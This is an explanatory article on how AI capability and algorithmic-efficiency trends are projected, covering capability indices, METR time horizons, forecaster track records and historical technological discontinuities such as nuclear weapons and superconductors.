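# Projecting AI Capability and Algorithmic Efficiency, and How Such Forecasts Miss Sudden Change

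## What is being projected, and what counts as a break

AI capability projection is the practice of estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when, by extending recent trends. These include trends in what developers put into the systems (computing power, data and better methods) and in the results, mostly test scores. Investors use these projections to decide how many data centers to fund. Armed forces use them to plan purchases years ahead, and governments use them to choose which models a rule should cover. Most of the work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

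### Training, compute and efficiency

In pretraining, the first of two main stages of training, a language model processes an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 3, using base-2 logarithms. Its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it guessed at random among eight options. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity.

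The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a computer can check the answers. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage begins, so it does not reflect the gains. This matters when reading charts of recent years because heavier reinforcement learning was one of the changes behind the "reasoning models" of 2024 and after, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

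Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten; 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it rises when methods or data improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the two into one equation:

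C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much each proportional increase in compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), which is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this factor. It is the amount of compute that would have given the same capability with the methods of some reference date.

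Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold (round numbers; measured efficiency rates vary widely). Effective compute would then grow 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two. Training compute alone would grow 16-fold over the same two years.

The equation holds k fixed, so a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may instead be scale-dependent improvements, whose advantage grows with training compute, but they lacked the data to test for this. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a level of capability that leading models have already reached. It is comparatively easy to observe, but it may run at a different speed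 from progress at the frontier.

### Doubling times and straight lines

Forecasters usually express steady growth as a doubling time. Growth of 4-fold a year means a doubling every six months, and 12-fold a year means one about every 3.3 months. On an ordinary chart, growth like this looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

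Much of the appeal of a logarithmic scale is that a straight line is easy to extend. The scale also makes errors look small. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a forecast that is off by a year on the date is off by a factor of 3.3 on the level, which looks like a modest gap on a chart covering several powers of ten.

### The capability index

Most users of a forecast care about what a model can do, more than about compute or loss, which are inputs or by-products. Forecasts of capability draw on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark measures only a narrow range of ability, since early models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within months or years.

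A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built on the approach of Ho and colleagues, which adapts a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

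C is again the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models whose capability is close to D. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer estimates these values by finding the set that best reproduces the whole table of known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. For example, if one model has scores on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and another has scores on the intermediate benchmark and a new one, the shared benchmark links the old one to the new one.

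Benchmarks differ a good deal in slope. Epoch AI compares two of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A rapid rise in scores on a steep benchmark can therefore reflect a small gain in capability.

The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method did not build in the roughly straight line that Ho and colleagues found when they plotted their scores against time.

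The index assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one involving images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index may also overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

### The time horizon

The other main measure expresses capability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person seconds, while others took eight hours or more. Skilled professionals spent a total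 of 2,529 hours on timed attempts at most of the tasks, and the typical time of the successful attempts at a task became its length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

For every model the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here, t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The estimated horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates gave a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That figure is now out of date, but later charts still follow the same method.

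A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, but people often misread it as how long the system can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

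The slope of such a chart seems more trustworthy than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the slope.

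An apparent break can also come from the way capability is measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from about 2 minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on a logarithmic chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but a model whose horizon passes through the 2-to-30-minute range could appear to jump when its ability has changed little. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

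The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Equal increases in the index correspond to equal multiples of the horizon, so when the index rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. Both measures depend on testing the models, and most testing covers public ones. Neither can capture hidden progress, meaning gains in methods, data or models that outsiders cannot observe.

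### Jumps and changes of slope

A break is a departure from the trend, and it comes in two forms. A jump is a one-off gain far above the trend. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress, without a one-off gain.

In a study of historical technologies, the research group AI Impacts (2019) measured the size of jumps in years. It calculated how many years the progress since the last data point would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that actually passed. For example, if a quantity has doubled every year and then rises 32-fold in a single year, it has made five doublings, or five years of progress, in one year, which is a four-year jump. Under this rule, a long standstill followed by a sudden return to the trend does not count as a jump.

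The size of the jump depends on the curve one assumes beforehand. If the yearly figures in the example were 1, 2, 4 and 8 before the quantity reached 256, someone who fitted a straight line to the early figures would estimate past progress at 2.3 units a year and call the same event a jump of about 105 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit technologies that improve slowly, such as ships and bridges. But for something that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is a more than 100,000-fold increase, so a jump in AI could upset plans across the field and still be too small to count as substantial.

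After a change of slope, the gap from the old trend starts small and keeps growing. The table extends the example, first with a jump followed by a return to the old doubling, then with a permanent shift to 32-fold growth a year.

| Year | Old trend | Jump, then old rate | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |

At the end of year 1, the data in the last two columns are identical, but the forecasts they support are far apart. The quantity reaches 1,024 in year 10 on the old trend, in year 6 with the jump, and in year 2 with the new slope.

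One more data point would settle a case this extreme, but real cases are milder. Suppose the level after a year is 4 instead of 2, either because one extra year of progress arrived at once or because the rate has doubled. Three months later, the level would be 4.8 under the first explanation and 5.7 under the second, and ordinary differences between models can easily be as large as that gap.

Ho and colleagues used simulated benchmark scores to test how soon a forecaster could detect an acceleration. With moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, which seems about right.

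A jump and a change in slope sometimes occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and earlier ones, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. A dispute in November 2026 raised a similar question about progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The pseudonymous *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos family of models, plus a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted quite well.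 There were few data points, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Three views of the practice

Forecasters disagree about how far to trust these trend lines. Some think extending the recent trend is the best guide available, because steady growth has persisted through many changes of method and rival approaches have done worse. Others think breaks are common enough in the history of technology, and likely enough in AI, to make a forecast that assumes none unreliable. Naam (2026) takes a third view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on how developers use AI internally that the charts measure performance on benchmarks and greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real work.

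## The case for extending the trend

A year of AI progress is the sum of many changes, such as faster chips, larger clusters, cleaner data and adjustments to training. If a year contains n independent improvements of similar importance, and the size of each varies by as much as its average, the year's total varies by only about 1/√n of its average, which is 10% for a hundred improvements and 50% for four. A forecaster can therefore roughly estimate next year's total without knowing which ideas will succeed.

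This argument assumes that no single improvement dominates the total and that the improvements don't all depend on one cause, such as research budgets. AI's record is short, so the best test of the argument comes from older technologies.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and described all of them with one equation:

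y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs fall. The last term, n_t, is that year's random shock, and K is the typical size (standard deviation) of these shocks. This is called a random walk with drift. It differs from an ordinary fitted line in what happens after a surprise. A fitted line treats an unusually good year as a temporary deviation and expects the cost to return to the line. In a random walk the gain is permanent, and the next year starts from the new level. The forecast for τ years ahead therefore begins at the latest cost and adds τ years of average drift:

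forecast of y_{t+τ} = y_t + μτ

If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate between now and the target year, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. A slightly wrong slope causes a larger forecast error the further one extends it, which is why τ is squared, and a longer record reduces this error.

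To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond put themselves in the position of a forecaster in each past year, with only the previous six years of data, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for the part of one year's shock that carries over into the next, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. The variance becomes

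K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

Their own example is the price of solar modules. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt, and 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The term in square brackets is 66.2 and the full variance is 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03. Two standard deviations on the logarithmic scale are a factor of 7.9 in either direction, which gives a 95% band from $0.02 to $1.18. The same calculation for nearer years shows how the band widens as the forecast reaches further ahead.

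| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the allowance for runs, the formula would have given about 1%.

They accept that trends break, but think breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. Several of the technologies in their data changed course, and they calibrated the error bands on a record that includes the resulting errors. Adding causal information doesn't obviously improve forecasts much. The main rival to a time trend is Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that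 their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 technologies by looking at their full histories, so they left out nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. They also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable, and AI improves faster than any technology in the sample. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest in the sample, had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83, more than five times the K of solar modules.

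### Judgment against the line

Experts can in principle see things that a trend line doesn't show. Farmer and Lafond think forecasters should use expert opinion alongside trends, but they point out that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a more direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly geopolitical events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current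 trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

That is a good result for trend lines, though perhaps less impressive than it sounds. A rule that predicts no change also did well, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The forecasters underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts.

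People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who made forecasts around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. They were too high on one coding benchmark (88% against 80.9%) and too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62% against 82%). Many had simply argued that Cybench looked hard, so Epoch AI suspects that their forecasts were too low partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

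Intuition can also lead people to forecast faster progress than the trend implies. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems automating AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring 8-hour time horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical trend, with no very large jumps.

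### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026). Todd scored his forecasts from the previous 18 months against those of superforecasters, AI researchers, the general public and company leaders. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025. The table gives the main results, with revenue annualized (the current rate multiplied up to a full year).

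| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
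| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were more bullish than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts came closer but still underestimated it. In the last row, which comes from a survey of over a thousand published AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer for a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 28 years too late. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

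The sceptics' one clear success was on the economy. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none.

Scoring the forecasts in October exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because several of the questions run to the end of 2026. By October a forecast could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of the year may prove too high, for example, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. But the timing doesn't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, where the score passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early.

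In March 2025 Todd published an essay with figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. By his count, about three of these were on track and three or four were too slow. He gives two main reasons for the slow ones. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also misread low benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve behind the capability index, a gain in capability that lifts a score from 2% to 4% would lift a score of 10% to about 18.5%.

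### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast what the longest reported 50% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

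In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by early March she thought her guess for the end of the year was much too low. METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that were hard enough. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. With ten months still to go, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

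Most of the trouble came from the choice of trend. The notes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* work out what different stretches of the same chart imply, always starting from five hours:

| Period used | Doubling time | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, close to the long-run rate, and adjusted it slightly upwards. She concludes that she would probably have done better to use the previous year alone.

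Later results support her. METR published new measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Three doublings of 3.5 months, starting from five hours in late November 2025, give 40 hours in early October 2026. The line through 2025 alone was therefore very nearly right, and the revised guess of over 100 hours may turn out too high. The exact match shouldn't be given too much weight, because ErnestScribbler found uncertainty in the levels.

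Another of her January forecasts used a recent trend from the start. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. She also calculated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath, but guessed 80% because she thought progress slows as scores approach the maximum. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166 on the index. The actual FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September, so the trend-based estimate was too low and lowering it to 80% made the forecast worse.

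### Why trend-followers were also too slow

Some of these misses may be ordinary error. Farmer and Lafond's method can roughly estimate the size of such errors for time horizons, although they designed it for costs. In their sample, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A doubling time of 212 days is a rate of about 1.2 a year on the logarithmic scale, which implies a K of 0.93. With six years of data, the standard deviation one year ahead is then about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7. The long-run forecast of 16 hours would therefore have a one-standard-deviation band of about 6 to 45 hours. A result of 50 hours would be only just outside that band, so ordinary error could explain it without a break in the trend.

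This band is probably too wide. It relies on a relationship that Farmer and Lafond fitted to slower technologies, and the time horizon has grown more steadily than that relationship predicts. ryan_greenblatt gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025, or growth of about 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold a year. If K were half as large, 50 hours would be more than two standard deviations from the band's centre, which is hard to attribute to chance. Each growth rate is also higher than the last, but three figures are too few to settle much, and runs of fast years are normal in Farmer and Lafond's data.

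The misses of the many forecasts that erred in the same direction are closer to one observation than to several, because a general speed-up in AI would raise scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks together.

A badly chosen trend seems the better explanation for the error in forecasting the time horizon, since a line through the most recent year did well. It also explains part of Todd's error, because he gave too much weight to the older, slower rate. But Farmer and Lafond's results go against the advice to use only recent data. Their forecasts kept improving as they lengthened the record from 4 years to 16, as one would expect if each technology has a roughly constant rate of progress. If shorter records work better for AI, it is probably because the underlying rate changed.

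Short records have a drawback too. In the simple formula, with K held fixed, using one yearly change instead of six makes the forecast's standard deviation about 31% larger one year ahead and about 81% larger five years ahead. So relying on the latest data for a forecast of next year does little harm if the rate hasn't changed and helps a lot if it has. Doing the same for a forecast of 2031 is much riskier, and Todd's compromise between the two rates looks more sensible there than it did in hindsight.

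Other forecasts missed for reasons that have little to do with the choice of years. The AI researchers who expected a famous mathematical problem to remain unsolved by AI until 2054 had no past results to extend, because AI had not yet solved any such problem. Revenue forecasters did have past figures, but growth sped up. Epoch AI notes that many of the forecasters in its survey seemed to assume that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, so even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion instead of the actual $30.4 billion.

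Whether a forecast seems to have missed a break or extended the wrong trend depends partly on when one judges it. If progress sped up in 2024, then in early 2025 a forecaster had about a year of evidence for the new rate and five years for the old one, so a forecast between the two was reasonable. By late 2026, the same forecast looks like the result of a poor choice of data. Extending the trend worked well once the new rate had lasted long enough to measure, but it did not predict the change in rate.

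## The case for expecting breaks

Forecasts matter most just before a break, when extending the trend fails. How much this counts against trend lines depends on how often breaks occur. The AI Impacts study of historical technologies is the largest attempt to measure that frequency.

### A search for jumps

AI Impacts collected technologies that might have improved suddenly, drawing on its researchers' knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which it offered a bounty. For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered its history. At every data point, they extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the new point was. They judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to mean much.

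*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly broke from the trend, each bringing more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate all at once. Five more brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 events came at least ten years early, but on trends so noisy, short or sparse that the gap was not very surprising. The full tables cover 38 trends (Grace's introduction gives 37), and 12 of them contain at least one of the large, clear jumps.

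| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
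| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The average trend had about a 0.1% chance a year of a large, clear jump, but these jumps accounted for 14% of its progress. The yearly rate is low partly because some of the records run for thousands of years, while most of the jumps came after 1800. The study also left out jumps equal to less than ten years of progress, so it doesn't show how common these smaller jumps are, though they would matter in AI.

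Jumps often came with a new rate of progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. Some of this overlap may come from the method, since the first record on a steeper slope can look like a jump when records are far apart. Grace thinks that is roughly what happened with the pyramids. The record height had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and then five successive pyramids raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century. Still, a forecaster who has just seen a jump has some reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

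### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of its weight. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a rating of about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the previous rate, and at more than three thousand under other reasonable assumptions about the earlier trend. If anything, the comparison understates the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery, while the older figures count only the explosive.

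There is no sign, however, that the first nuclear weapons cost less than conventional explosives for the same energy. In 2014 dollars, building one more 20-kiloton bomb in 1946 cost about $335 million, or $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Dividing the whole cost of the programme among the nine bombs built by then gives about $111,000 a ton. TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. These conventional prices are too low because they cover only the explosive material. The big savings seem to have come later. A US plan from 2013 for 3,000 weapons works out at very roughly $400 a ton.

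So a forecaster in 1940 who tracked explosive power per dollar might have seen no break in 1945. That is limited reassurance, because with enough measures to choose from, someone can nearly always find one that moved smoothly. And the power of a single bomb changed military strategy after the war far more than the price of a ton of explosive did.

### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For mercury, the first superconductor, identified in 1911, that temperature is 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C). Over the next 75 years the record temperature rose by about 0.41 K a year and stayed below 30 K. Physicists took the accepted theory of superconductivity, from 1957, to rule out anything much warmer than 30 K, which seemed to explain why the record had stayed so low.

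In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at 35 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this as a jump of 26 years, meaning that it came 26 years earlier than the previous trend predicted. The following year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 K. The 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, a jump of 140 years. Other materials in the same family soon raised the record past 130 K, and the average rate of progress rose to 5.7 K a year, about 14 times the old rate.

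The first ceramic superconductor surprised theorists more than it surprised anyone following the chart of record temperatures, because 35 K was only slightly above the previous record. The chart alone gave little hint of the much larger jump to come, but a forecaster who noticed that the ceramic belonged to a new class of material and had broken a supposed limit would have had about a year's warning.

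### Penicillin and the choice of cases

Many famous inventions did not cause jumps. Syphilis was one of penicillin's main uses, but Grace reports no jump of even ten years' progress in either deaths or cases. US deaths from the disease fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before it could have been in wide use. An effective drug already existed, and for patients who took the treatment, penicillin seems to have worked little better, though it was much less unpleasant. Treatment had been improving rapidly before penicillin, as the older drug had itself replaced mercury and deliberate infection with malaria.

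The two AI trends in the study were also gradual. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend set by earlier entrants in an image-labelling contest, though that trend was just two years old. The ratings of chess programs rose evenly between 1984 and 2018, except for a single point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts examined penicillin and the other trends because somebody suspected a jump, so its finding that 32% of them contained a large one is weak evidence about technology in general. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. Farmer and Lafond's cost data, which support extending the trend, have nearly the opposite bias because they include only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. A technology picked at random would probably jump less often than the AI Impacts sample suggests and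 be harder to predict than Farmer and Lafond's data suggest.

### What produces jumps

The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how a threshold can turn gradual progress into a jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it couldn't fly far enough, so for 16 years aircraft became faster without affecting the transatlantic record. When their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed, the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

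The intercontinental missile had a similar threshold, set by physics. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out very fast to travel far. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone watching rockets could have predicted this jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and the speed needed to reach another continent could be calculated. The combined speed record for all ways of crossing the ocean gave no sign of this until 1957.

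Other jumps came from a new class of method or material, as when telegraph cables replaced fast ships and ceramics replaced the older superconducting metals. AI Impacts attributes the nuclear jump mainly to the enormous gap between the energy in atomic nuclei and in chemical bonds. The chain reaction, which needs a minimum mass of material, gets more attention but seems to matter less to the size of the jump.

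A sudden rise in spending can also cause a break. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the money came all at once because the bomb was already worth building by the time anyone knew it was possible. The United States started almost as soon as it realized the idea was feasible. A few years earlier, even physicists generally did not think such weapons could exist, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, so nobody had considered the investment and rejected it.

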